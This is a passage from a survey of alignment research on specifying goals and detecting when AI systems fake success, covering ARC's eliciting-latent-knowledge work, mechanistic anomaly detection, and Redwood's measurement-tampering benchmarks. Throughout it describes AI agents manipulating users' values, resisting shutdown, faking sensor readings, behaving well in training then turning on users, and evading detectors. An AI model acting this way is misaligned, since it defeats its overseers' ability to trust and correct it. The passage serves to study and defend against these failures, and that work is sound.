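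In the first test world, the specification described an environment variable that the agent does not observe, and only *r* matched. The specification would have failed if no variable or two variables had matched. A more realistic utility function might equal 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent would then need to find both John Smith and health in its model, perhaps from text, photographs and recordings. Hibbard assumes that recognition algorithms will do this, and that an agent that finds no match will either fail or keep learning.

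Most of the difficulty lies in satisfying that assumption. According to *Universal agents and utility functions*, an essay about AIXI, describing the patterns people value is a strictly harder problem than specifying rewards.

A capable agent at least has a model to search. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent can pursue many different goals, its policy is enough to work out approximately how its environment responds to actions. The guarantee is trivial for agents that can achieve only the shortest goals, and the guaranteed accuracy improves as agents can achieve goals that take more steps. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a related theorem by Richens and Everitt that an agent that adapts almost perfectly to local changes in its environment reveals an approximate causal model of whatever affects its utility. These theorems show that the information is present,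 but not which activations in a network represent a diamond.

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, AI safety researcher Abram Demski considers teaching a system a concept by example. Suppose designers want a system to build bridges. They could train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to recognise bridge-building in camera images. The system could fool the classifier by playing a video of bridge-building in front of the camera. The designers could add that trick to the training data as a negative example, but they could not anticipate every trick.

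Demski's second design trains the classifier on the world model's states instead. It should then reject an unfamiliar trick for the right reason: nobody is building a bridge. When the world model changes, designers can refit the classifier to the original examples. Refitting would also deal with a swap from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9).

However, people labelled those examples, and a good world model may represent that fact. The concept "a situation that people recorded and labelled as bridge-building for this system" fits the examples at least as well as "building a bridge". More negative examples cannot rule it out, because people would have to label the same example both positive and negative. One commenter on the essay imagines a system that learns to produce whatever would have made a person apply the label, even if nobody is left to see it. The commenter still suspects the design is close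 to something that works.

If every label is correct, both concepts fit the examples equally well, and training might favour the intended one, "building a bridge", because it seems simpler. But when people mislabel examples, the labelling concept fits better because it also predicts their mistakes.

As a remedy, Demski suggests having the system ask people about hypothetical cases, such as a bridge being built in a world where nobody labels anything. Only the intended concept counts this as bridge-building. But the system would have to explain its learned model in terms people understand, and Demski does not claim to know how to do this.

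### Manipulating the reward or the person

Demski distinguishes two wireheading problems in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021). In the easy problem, an agent seizes control of its own reward. Designers can avoid this by having the agent evaluate future outcomes with its current scoring rule.

In the hard problem, an agent is supposed to satisfy human values that it is still learning, and it changes those values to make them easier to satisfy. A belief-based reward does not prevent this, because the agent need not be deluded. If it persuades its user to want rocks and then delivers rocks, it correctly believes that the user has what they want.

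Designers could respond by having the agent serve only the values a person has at this moment, or had a moment ago, since it can no longer influence those. The agent's goal then shifts as the person's values change. Designers could instead have the agent always serve the values the person had when they switched it on. That goal is more stable, but the agent might later manipulate the person, or resist being shut down, to serve those earlier values.

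Demski also discusses a proposal, probably from Stuart Armstrong, to delete from the agent's planning model every path by which it could manipulate someone. It is unclear how to identify those paths, and deleting them can produce strange plans. Suppose Sally and Ben are in the same room and would react identically to a message. An agent that must treat Sally as immune to manipulation might plan for them to disagree, even though they never will.

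A commenter objects, much as Turner would, that none of this seems relevant to agents that don't end up caring about reward. Another commenter replies that the problem is more general, because feedback on outputs cannot discourage a network that has learned to model the feedback process instead of the intended concept.

### When a better model no longer contains the goal

Even if designers find the right concept, the agent may later learn a model that lacks it. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of states and objects a model uses to describe the world. Suppose programmers tell an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal no longer has an obvious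 meaning.

Observation-based goals avoid ontological crises because the set of possible observations stays the same whatever the agent thinks causes them. De Blanc still rejects these goals because the agent may manipulate its reward signal.

De Blanc instead proposes translating each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one, then applying the old utility function. A program tests how well each model can reproduce the other's predictions under a given translation. It translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, and translates the result back. It does the same in the other direction and also compares what the two models predict the agent will see. It then chooses the translation with the smallest total mismatch.

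In the worked example, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. It believes the corridor has four positions, then learns there are five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. The best translation found was roughly as follows:

| Position in the new model | Position in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
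| 3 | 2 or 3, about 50% each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The agent therefore still assigns a utility of 1 to the right end and 0 to everywhere else, as most people would expect. Goals in the middle of the corridor translate less exactly. If the agent had wanted to stand at old position 3, it would now value new position 4 at 1 and new position 3 at about 0.5.

This was the best result from ten runs of a search, which found several different answers. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and requires too much computation for large ones, so it is more useful as an illustration of the problem than as a solution.

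### The pointers problem

De Blanc's agent starts with a goal that its programmers defined precisely, but AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that human values are hard to specify even before any model changes, because they depend on hidden variables in people's own models of the world. People care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, all of which they infer from what they see and hear. They also care whether others are really happy, regardless of what they themselves believe.

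Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks a world low if its news reports show mass graves, but fails to notice killings that nobody reported. The AI concludes that people want to keep mass killings out of the news. It has learned what affects the person's estimate of how good a world is, which is different from what the person values.

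People can value things they never think about, because deciding only requires comparing the options. If a person's utility is a sum of terms, one for each part of the world, and a choice affects only one term, the person can ignore the others. For the same reason, we can't learn from their choices how much they value the happiness of a stranger they will never affect.

The pointers problem is to find out what, if anything, a hidden variable in one model corresponds to in the world or in another model. An AI that adopts a person's model will inherit its mistakes. If the AI uses a better model, the variables the person cares about may not exist in that model, as in Wentworth's extreme example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy.

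Demski replies that a world without ghosts need not be a problem if the person's beliefs already determine how they would adjust to learning that ghosts don't exist. The case is harder if someone's whole morality rests on pleasing ancestral ghosts and they would not trust their own reaction to that discovery. They might keep their values and drop the explanation, or drop both, and would need philosophical help to decide. A commenter is less worried because most of a person's values do not depend on ghosts, and someone who stopped believing in them would still protect their family.

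Demski's main example is depression. People may treat it as a single hidden condition, while an AI may model it only as a group of symptoms that reinforce one another. Demski suggests that the AI should use a model that, by people's own standards, tracks what they care about, rather than aim to convince them that it has cured depression. A patient can believe that an expert psychiatrist judges depression better than they do, without understanding how. This approach avoids an exact translation between people's concept of depression and the AI's, but it relies on people to tell a trustworthy expert from a persuasive one.

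A reviewer of Wentworth's essay, who notes its similarity to de Blanc's paper, proposes a way to prevent the crisis. The designer fixes a loose model that leaves many details open, and the agent considers only theories that come with a translation back into that model. The reward is defined on the loose model, so it applies to every theory the agent could adopt. However, the loose model can never change, and it is unclear what the agent should do when two theories predict the same observations but translate differently.

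Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for concepts that are certain to translate from one agent's model of the world to another's. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, such as two distant portions of a gas. Each agent uses a hidden variable to explain everything the two portions have in common, but Alice and Bob may use different variables. Alice can guarantee that her variable is computable from Bob's, whatever his is, only if either portion alone would reveal her variable's value. Temperature qualifies when the gas is in equilibrium, because each portion reveals it and, once it is known, the details of one portion give no further information about the other.

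The condition is necessary because Bob could use the complete state of either portion as the hidden variable, and Alice's variable would then have to be computable from that portion alone.

This improves on hoping that concepts will match, but such variables do not always exist, and the useful ones are mostly approximate. The theorem also assumes that both agents make the same predictions about the things in question. The four-position and five-position models of the corridor make different predictions, so the theorem gives no guarantee there. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, an essay from June 2026, criticizes this line of work for having too few worked examples and connecting them too loosely to the mathematics.

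### Facts that no observation reveals

If the agent's model learns by predicting observations, nothing in its training leads it to represent facts that will never affect what it observes. As a partial remedy, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent only when it is clear that the task is finished. The agent then has an incentive to produce evidence of success, for instance by clearing the fake diamonds from its view before it stops.

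Rewarding an agent for what it believes works only where evidence could correct a false belief. In a later comment on the pointers problem, Wentworth imagines paying to have one's name engraved on a plaque aboard a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. The customer cares whether the name is there, but would never find out if someone removed the plaque at the last minute. An agent that had engraved the name would likewise keep believing the plaque was aboard, and a belief-based rule would keep rewarding it.

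## The diamond in the vault: getting a model to report what it knows

To base a reward on what a model believes, we need a way to find out what it believes. One way is to train the model to answer questions, but its answers might not be honest. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains why, using an imaginary building called the SmartVault.

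The SmartVault holds a diamond. Its sensors and machinery are too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI operates them. The core of the AI is a neural network, called the predictor, that takes in the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch predicted videos and rate how safe the diamond looks, and another model learns to predict their ratings. The AI searches through many sequences of actions and carries out one whose predicted video looks good.

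Some sequences of actions keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief take it but leave a convincing fake on the pedestal, or a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. People rate the videos equally because they look the same and the actions are too complicated to follow. The owner could install more cameras, but the AI's search might then find plans that fool those too.

The predictor, however, has to represent the difference. It can correctly predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft only if its calculations somehow reflect the fake or the picture. This is latent knowledge, which a model represents internally but does not necessarily report.

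Designers could get at this knowledge by adding a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter is honest, people can reject a plan when the answer is no, even if they don't understand how the trick works.

### Two reporters with the same training score

People can train the reporter only on questions they can answer themselves. They could let a weak AI run the vault, so that they can follow its plans and any attempts at tampering are obvious. They would train the reporter to answer correctly in these easy cases and hope that it also answers honestly in hard ones. This could work because the predictor already represents what is happening, and putting that into words may be the most natural way to answer.

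To show how it could fail, Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayesian networks, which are sets of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Given the values of some variables, a network yields probabilities for the rest. A person's network might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the thief's bag". The predictor's network might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there.

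One possible reporter, the direct translator, converts the predictor's variables into the person's. It finds the points where the predictor places the diamond and checks whether they lie inside the vault. Another, the human simulator, uses only the video and the actions, and answers with what a person who saw them would conclude.

Here is how each would answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?"

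| Case | Used in training? | What a person would conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quiet night, with the diamond in view | Yes | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries the diamond past the camera | Yes | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and clumsily tapes a photograph of it over the lens | Yes | It is gone | No | No |
| A strong AI's plan swaps the diamond for a perfect fake | No | It is there | No | Yes |

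Both reporters get every training case right, so the data does not favour the honest one. Their answers differ only on the perfect fake, and people cannot add that case to the training data because they would label it wrongly.

Wrong labels would make the problem worse. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and get ten wrong because a trick fools them. The direct translator matches 990 of the labels and the human simulator matches all 1,000, so training favours the simulator. Demski's bridge classifier had the same problem. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume perfect labels, which gives each training method its best chance of working.

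### A game between a builder and a breaker

Christiano and colleagues test ideas with a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train an honest reporter, and the breaker describes a situation in which that method would produce a dishonest one. The builder can try to show that the situation is implausible. If it could happen, even if it is unlikely, the method has failed and the builder must propose another.

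To win, the breaker has to describe a reporter that gives a clearly wrong answer to a clear question even though the model knows the right answer. Nobody has formally defined what a model knows, so the players rely on signs. One strong sign is that the model correctly predicts an event's visible effects but answers that the event didn't happen. Borderline questions, such as whether an object that an AI assembled from scratch is really a strawberry, don't count.

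Honest answers to plain questions may be enough for safety. If people can find out whether they are really safe and well, they can let their wiser future selves answer harder questions about what they want.

### Giving the reporter better teachers

People could try to add harder cases to the training data. For example, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could discover, and the operator exploits flaw 9. The observer thinks to check only flaws 12, 17 and 90, and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer now gives the wrong answer, while the direct translator gives the right one.

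The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all 100 flaws. This reporter passes every training case the operator can devise, but it fails when the AI exploits a flaw that depends on physics no human understands.

The builder could then have AI assistants teach people about the world until they understand whatever the AI understands. Christiano and colleagues grant that the assistants might be entirely honest, but object to how much computation this would take. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's numbers to reduce its errors, may learn to make good predictions with much less computation than it takes to learn to explain them. For instance, training a network to predict how proteins fold might take far less computation than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. ARC wants a method that adds only a little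 to the computation needed to train the AI. Within that limit, training could still produce a reporter that simulates the best-informed person the limit allows, and the AI might know something that this person does not.

A more speculative method, imitative generalization, searches for the change to people's model of the world that would most improve their predictions. It avoids the slow work of teaching, but the best model it finds may have no variable for diamonds or thieves. People would then have a model that predicts the camera's images very well, but they wouldn't know how to use it to find out about the diamond. De Blanc's agent had a similar problem when it adopted a new model in which its goal had no obvious meaning.

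Christiano and colleagues call matching the two sets of concepts "ontology identification". They cannot yet describe a procedure for checking a match, though they think people might quickly recognise the right one if they saw it.

### Making dishonesty more expensive

Since better data did not rule out every dishonest reporter, the builder next tries penalizing reporters for how they work. If the labels are perfect, the honest and dishonest reporters answer the training questions equally well, so training should produce whichever has the lower penalty.

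A penalty on complexity favors the translator over the human simulator only while translation is the simpler job. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, whereas the translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the size of the dictionary depends on the predictor and the size of the simulator depends on people, so translation could become the more complicated job as the predictor grows. If the predictor represents the world as physical fields, for example, the translator has to get from fields to atoms, from atoms to solid objects, and from there to diamonds.

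The builder could penalise computing time instead. The simulator has to reason through a person's model to answer even one question, while the translator may be able to look up something the predictor has already worked out. The breaker replies that the training questions might need only easy reasoning. Simulating a person would then take a fixed, modest amount of time, while a translator for a predictor with ten trillion variables might have to combine many of them. This counterexample is less decisive than the one about complexity, because a clever choice of training questions might make simulation so slow that the penalty always favours the translator. Christiano and colleagues leave that possibility open.

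Another penalty applies to reporters that use results from late in the predictor's computation. The predicted video comes last, and the simulator needs it, whereas the translator can use earlier results. Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and much later the screen rips. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has represented the theft, but the simulator also needs the later prediction of whether a person will see the rip. The penalty should therefore favour the translator.

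A more careful thief defeats this penalty by tampering with the camera first and taking the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the tampering is complete, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the thief may or may not take it. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it can show either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. It would answer that the diamond is safe, and the thief could then take it.

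The translator also depends on the details of one predictor, just as a dictionary works for only one language, while the simulator works with any predictor that outputs a video. The builder could therefore penalise reporters that work with many predictors. The breaker replies with a simulator that first checks which predictor it has and gives nonsense answers unless it is the expected one. This check is easy to add if the predictor is easy to describe, as a simulation of a few physical laws would be, however many atoms it contained.

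Finally, people could compare answers across cases. Suppose two thefts are almost identical, but the camera catches only one. A reporter that reveals only the visible theft is probably a human simulator. To pass this test, a dishonest reporter would have to predict which checks people will make and keep its answers consistent across them. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some such strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to establish the truth. They also consider whether the strategy would take less computation than honesty, but describe their argument on this point as "very far from watertight".

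By the end of the game, every proposal has a counterexample, but the later counterexamples require more special circumstances: easy training questions, a simple predictor, or a way of fooling every consistency check that takes little computation. Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

### Real networks may be kinder

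A method can fail in an imagined worst case and still work in every network that anyone builds. Real networks do not reason with tidy Bayesian networks, and gradient descent may find the direct translator. Some evidence supports this. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple probes of the models' internal activations still usually recovered the right answer, even for many questions harder than those used to fit the probes. But people already knew the answers to those questions, so the experiment could not test whether probes work when a model knows something that no person does.

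Christiano and colleagues reply that there is no obvious reason why a method that can handle a messy network would fail on a simple one, and that messiness would probably make honesty harder to train. They also worry that a method that works on AI systems as capable as people may break down soon afterwards, leaving little time to find another. Testing a method with a thought experiment also takes much less time than building it.

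According to Christiano and colleagues, optimists generally hope either that honesty on easy questions will carry over to hard ones, or that weaker AI systems that people can still check will solve the problem before stronger ones arrive. Both seem possible, but the SmartVault's search makes the first risky to rely on. Suppose a reporter wrongly approves only one plan in a million. A search through a billion plans would come across about a thousand that it wrongly approves, and if those are the cheapest or most effective plans, the AI may well choose one. A reporter that is honest in nearly every ordinary case could therefore still be unsafe to use as part of a reward.

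### Looking for the normal reason

In November 2022, Christiano described another approach in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Designers would ask whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason, rather than try to translate everything the predictor knows.

The proposal is to start with a trusted set of cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault, then look for an explanation of how the network's calculations produce the same image in frame after frame. In a predictor that simulates physics, the explanation might be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. The next step is to check, for each new plan, whether that explanation also accounts for the prediction.

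Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The image stays the same, but the old explanation for that no longer works, because the atoms in front of the camera have changed. It now stays the same because the thief built something that looks like the diamond. Even an atom-for-atom copy would fail the check, since the arrangement of atoms would be there because the thief reproduced it rather than because it is stable.

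In mathematical terms, *f*(*x*) is some number calculated from the network's output for a case *x*, such as how clearly the predicted video shows a diamond. E[*f*] is its average over the trusted set. For a new case *x*\*, the method asks how much of the difference

*f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*]

comes from the same causes that make *f* vary within the trusted set. This differs from ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs. A network may handle a strange input in the usual way, or a familiar-looking one in a strange way.

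The Alignment Research Center gives a small example based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A pattern called a glider travels diagonally across the grid, and two sensors are placed so that a glider passing the first will reach the second exactly 200 steps later. In every trusted case, one glider sets off both sensors. In a later case, two separate gliders happen to set them off 200 steps apart. The readings are the same, but a successful detector would flag the later case because the cause is different.

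Such a detector might also catch an AI that behaves well in training only so that it will be deployed, and then acts against its users. The same parts of the network might produce both the good and the harmful behaviour, but Christiano hoped that the mechanisms explaining how the AI's answers vary in training would differ from those explaining how they vary after deployment.

The approach avoids having to translate the concept "diamond", but it needs a precise notion of explanation, which ARC did not have in 2022. It also needs a way to tell harmless surprises from harmful ones. Suppose an earthquake throws the diamond off its pedestal and the vault's robot arm puts it back. The diamond is still there, though not for the normal reason, so a strict detector would raise a false alarm.

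ARC has considered detecting tampering by removing parts of an AI's plan and checking whether the predicted camera images conflict. If the AI fakes the image on only one of two cameras, one will show a diamond and the other an empty pedestal. If it locks only one of two doors, it may lose the diamond, but the cameras will still agree. However, the test would also flag an AI that protects both cameras from a thief who is trying to tamper with them, because the cameras would disagree if it protected only one.

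### The programme in 2025 and 2026

*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), an outside visitor's account, describes the original problem as sensible philosophy that was hard to turn into experiments. By then the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had moved to a more concrete goal. Its *Competing with sampling* (November 2025) conjectures that an algorithm given a good explanation of a network's structure can estimate the network's average output at least as well as running the network on random inputs for the same amount of time. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle.

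Understanding the structure can greatly reduce the testing needed when failures are rare. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, so random testing would need about 10¹⁸ trials to measure it. Someone who knew the conditions could measure each one separately, with about three million trials in total. This understanding could also help with anomaly detection, because designers need to know why a network usually does well before they can tell when it has done well for a different reason.

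ARC now has an algorithm that beats random testing on average for simple networks with random weights. Trained networks are harder. In *AlgZoo*, Hilton (2026) reported that the largest trained model ARC more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and that ARC had tried and failed to fully understand one with 432. The most powerful AI models may have trillions. This gap is less serious because ARC wants algorithms to find and use the explanations, which people may never need to understand. But ARC has yet to show that such algorithms can explain even a modest trained network.

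Another worry is that the structure of a finished network might be hidden. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing of practical use beyond how it responds to inputs. ARC therefore plans to watch a network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

Even with that record, an algorithm would have to decide what is worth explaining. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, part of a 2025 series by former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, points out that a network's scheming may contribute nothing to its performance in training. An algorithm that explains only what improves performance could miss the scheming, and one that tries to explain everything would waste most of its effort. Someone at ARC later replied that ARC had much clearer answers to most of the series' questions in 2026 than in 2025.

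Anomaly detection itself has made less progress at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In June 2026, ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by the researcher Mike Winer, listed it as an optional part of the plan and mostly "on the back burner". Winer thinks it would cure both reward hacking and deceptive behaviour by AI systems if it worked, but he writes that "nobody has managed to turn it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture".

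Other researchers have developed practical versions without waiting for a full theory. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) estimates whether a new output relies on the same internal mechanisms as a trusted set of examples. The earlier *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) tested such detectors and concluded that they might be useful when little is at stake but probably need to improve before anyone relies on them when the stakes are higher.

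Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. *Returning to ARC* describes the programme as two bets. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely true. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the program, which he gives less than even odds. He puts the chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary at about 10%. But Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligent AI.

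Christiano still believes that good explanations would let designers base a training signal on the causes of what the cameras show. ARC has spent little time on this recently because Christiano expects finding any explanation at all to be harder.

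## Measurement tampering datasets: telling real success from faked measurements

While the Alignment Research Center looked for a theory of explanations, researchers at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, built practical tests. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four datasets for training and comparing detectors. In measurement tampering, an AI system manipulates several measurements so that they all indicate success, although it has not achieved the intended outcome.

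### Several measurements of one outcome

Each test case has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true label, which records whether the outcome really occurred. In trusted cases, which represent situations that people understand well enough to rule out tampering, the measurements always agree with the true label. In untrusted cases the measurements may be wrong, and a detector has to learn without the true labels.

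A case where every measurement indicates success is a real positive if the outcome occurred and a fake positive if it did not. The detector has to distinguish the two without training on any labelled fakes.

| Dataset | Outcome to detect | Measurements | How they can all be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short Python program leaves a "Diamond" object in a list | Checks of the list's shine, hardness and printed description | The program adds decoys or rewrites the checks |
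| Generated stories | An AI in a story will meet its profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records | The AI in the story plans to fake all three |
| Text properties | A passage meets a condition that triggers three edits | Whether the edited passage contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Other conditions trigger similar edits |
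| Function correctness | A function does what its description asks | The results of 5 to 10 test cases | A faulty function happens to pass every test |

Under the definitions used so far, the function dataset is closer to reward gaming, and it contains no tampering in the ordinary sense. In one example, a function that should add two numbers doubles the first one instead, and passes because the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

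### From a program to a verdict

In one program from the diamond dataset, the list starts with a single diamond. Code labelled "protector" runs first and, despite its name, fakes the measurements. It makes the shine check always return a diamond's value, puts a rock as hard as a diamond at the front of the list, and rewrites the list's description to mention a diamond. Code labelled "robber" then removes the last item, the real diamond. All three checks pass, although only the rock is left.

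In another program, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass to the end of the list, and the robber takes the glass. The same three checks pass, and the diamond is still there.

To build a detector, Roger and colleagues first trained a language model with 350 million parameters to predict the result of each check from the program alone. They then fitted a probe to the model's activations on trusted programs, which contain no tampering, and on untrusted programs whose checks disagree, which is a sign of botched tampering. For example, if the protector had forgotten to add the rock, the shine and description checks would have passed and the hardness check would have failed. About 3,000 of the 20,000 untrusted training programs had checks that disagreed.

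The probe then scores programs whose checks all pass. If what it learned from botched tampering also applies to successful tampering, it will score the program with the rock as more suspicious than the one with the glass. To turn scores into verdicts, Roger and colleagues fitted two bell curves to them, one for the presumed fakes and one for the presumed real positives. They used the curves to choose a cut-off that should let through 5% of the fakes, and it let through 3.8%.

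### How well the detectors worked

The benchmark's main score is AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

There were two simple baselines. One trains a model on the trusted cases and hopes that it will generalise correctly. The other trains it to predict the measurements in all cases and hopes that it will be less confident about fakes. A probe fitted to the true labels set the ceiling. Roger and colleagues compared these with the probe for evidence of tampering, described above, and three other main methods:

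- Dirtiness probing fits a probe to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fakes will look stranger than real successes.
- Probing after concept erasure removes the information about whether all the measurements passed from the activations, then fits a probe on trusted cases. The probe has to rely on something else, which may be the truth.
- Exclusion fine-tuning trains the model's overall verdict on every case except untrusted ones in which all the measurements passed, so that the verdict doesn't learn to count successful tampering as success.

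On the diamond dataset, all four methods beat the baselines. The probe for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Roger and colleagues say in one part of the paper that all four methods come close to the ceiling, but in another part that none do. In their online summary, *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, they conclude that no method comes close to matching training on true labels.

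The probe for evidence of tampering also did best on the stories and the text properties, but stayed well below the ceiling on both. On function correctness, no method beat the simple baselines. The model predicted individual test results poorly there, scoring 0.77 compared with 0.97 for the diamond checks, so it may have learned little about whether the functions worked. Mixed test results are also weak evidence of tampering, since an honest mistake can produce them.

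In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) repeated the test of the probe for evidence of tampering. The probe scored 0.985 on the diamond dataset and 0.961 on the stories, compared with the original scores, which they give as 0.95 and 0.86. They suspect that random differences in training explain the gap, and caution against comparing the two sets of results directly.

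A high score also doesn't show that the model understood the programs. When Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters, the detectors' scores hardly changed. This suggests that the model relied mostly on patterns in the data rather than its knowledge of Python.

Roger and colleagues found a more serious weakness when they added a note to each story stating whether the auditor's findings would conflict and whether there would be evidence of tampering. The probe for evidence of tampering then failed, probably because it had learned to recognise "the auditor will find evidence", which is false when tampering succeeds. The human simulator in the SmartVault fails in the same way. Training the whole model to predict evidence of tampering, instead of only a probe, worked much better, and some versions scored between 0.90 and 0.95.

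### Why tampering might be easier to detect than other secrets

In a later essay, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, the Redwood researchers argue that tampering has a structure that other kinds of hidden knowledge lack. Three measurements may conflict after a failed attempt to fake them, but they are usually all negative after a failed attempt to protect a diamond. The measurements also agree for the normal reason only after a real success, and Christiano's proposed anomaly detector looks for this difference. The researchers say they have no precise definition for deciding whether a dataset has this structure.

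A skilled tamperer might never leave measurements in conflict, and the best detector would then have nothing to learn from. Daniels and colleagues' method, ACE, avoids this problem because it doesn't use the untrusted measurements. It trains two classifiers that both get the trusted cases right, then increases their disagreement on the untrusted cases where they already disagree most. Ideally, one classifier tracks the diamond and the other tracks the measurements. On the diamond dataset, ACE scored within about 0.01 of the probe for evidence of tampering. However, the classifiers could also satisfy the training rule by disagreeing about something irrelevant.

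All of this requires an outcome that people could measure reliably if nobody interfered. Roger and colleagues think power plants meet this requirement because their worst failures, such as not generating electricity, are concrete and show up quickly. Research may not meet it if people can recognise good work only once the whole problem is solved.

### Models that answer Bob wrongly

Roger and colleagues trained their models to predict measurements, which left it unclear how much the models knew about the truth. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made sure their models had learned the right answers by training them to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in a question and to make a particular mistake when "Bob" appeared. In the addition dataset, Bob adds one to the first digit of the sum, so he accepts 23 + 45 = 78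 and rejects 23 + 45 = 68. They fine-tuned eight models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets, which produced 96 "quirky" models.

Mallen and colleagues fitted probes to Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. The model answers Alice's questions correctly, so a probe fitted to them could track either the truth or the model's answer. Testing on Bob's questions, where the two can differ, shows which one the probe tracks. Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, but those on later layers sometimes tracked the model's answer, perhaps because later layers are closer to producing it. Early layers contained little useful information.

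In practice, nobody would have correct labels for Bob's questions to help choose a layer. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe's improvement over guessing was at least 95% of the best layer's, measured on the kind of questions used to fit the probe.

They measured success as the share of a gap that the probe recovered. In the hardest test, they fitted probes to the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor was 0.53, the score of a probe that had learned Bob's answers. The ceiling was 0.87, the score of a probe fitted to correct labels on Alice's questions. The best method scored 0.79, so it recovered

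(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

of the gap, or 75% with unrounded scores. Without the move from easy to hard questions, it recovered 89%.

These averages combine very different results across subjects. In the easy-to-hard test, the same method recovered 92% of the gap for questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but only 40% for science questions. The training method also mattered. Most of the experiments trained a small set of added weights, which may leave earlier knowledge largely intact. When Mallen and colleagues retrained all the weights instead, recovery fell from 76% to 69% on the models they compared.

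The best method needed correct labels for the easy questions. Contrast-consistent search, which needs few labels, looks for a pattern that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to one. It recovered 54% of the gap when fitted to Alice's easy questions but only 15% when fitted to all the questions, including Bob's, so needing few labels didn't help it learn from the cases that people cannot label.

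Mallen and colleagues also tried anomaly detection, which flags activations unlike those from Alice's easy questions. The best detectors separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95. But every normal question contained the name "Alice", so a detector could succeed by noticing that the name was missing. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) replaced the two names with 16 in Alice's role and 16 in Bob's, and tested the detectors on names they had not seen. This made detection harder on most datasets, often much harder.

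On Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the average detector scored 0.97 on squaring numbers but only 0.53 on judging the sentiment of reviews. The second score is barely better than guessing, although the model had learned to answer as Bob on both tasks. Some mistakes may leave clearer traces in a model than others, so a detector's success on arithmetic is weak evidence of how well it will do on other tasks.

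### Truth probes and hidden knowledge since 2025

A probe can also be accurate on familiar statements without detecting truth in general. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes fitted to simple factual statements that were nearly perfect from the fourth layer of a network onward. On negated versions of the same statements, the probes at layers 4 to 10 mistook true for false, and false for true, in almost every case. The problem disappeared in the middle layers, which fits Mallen and colleagues' finding about which layers to probe.

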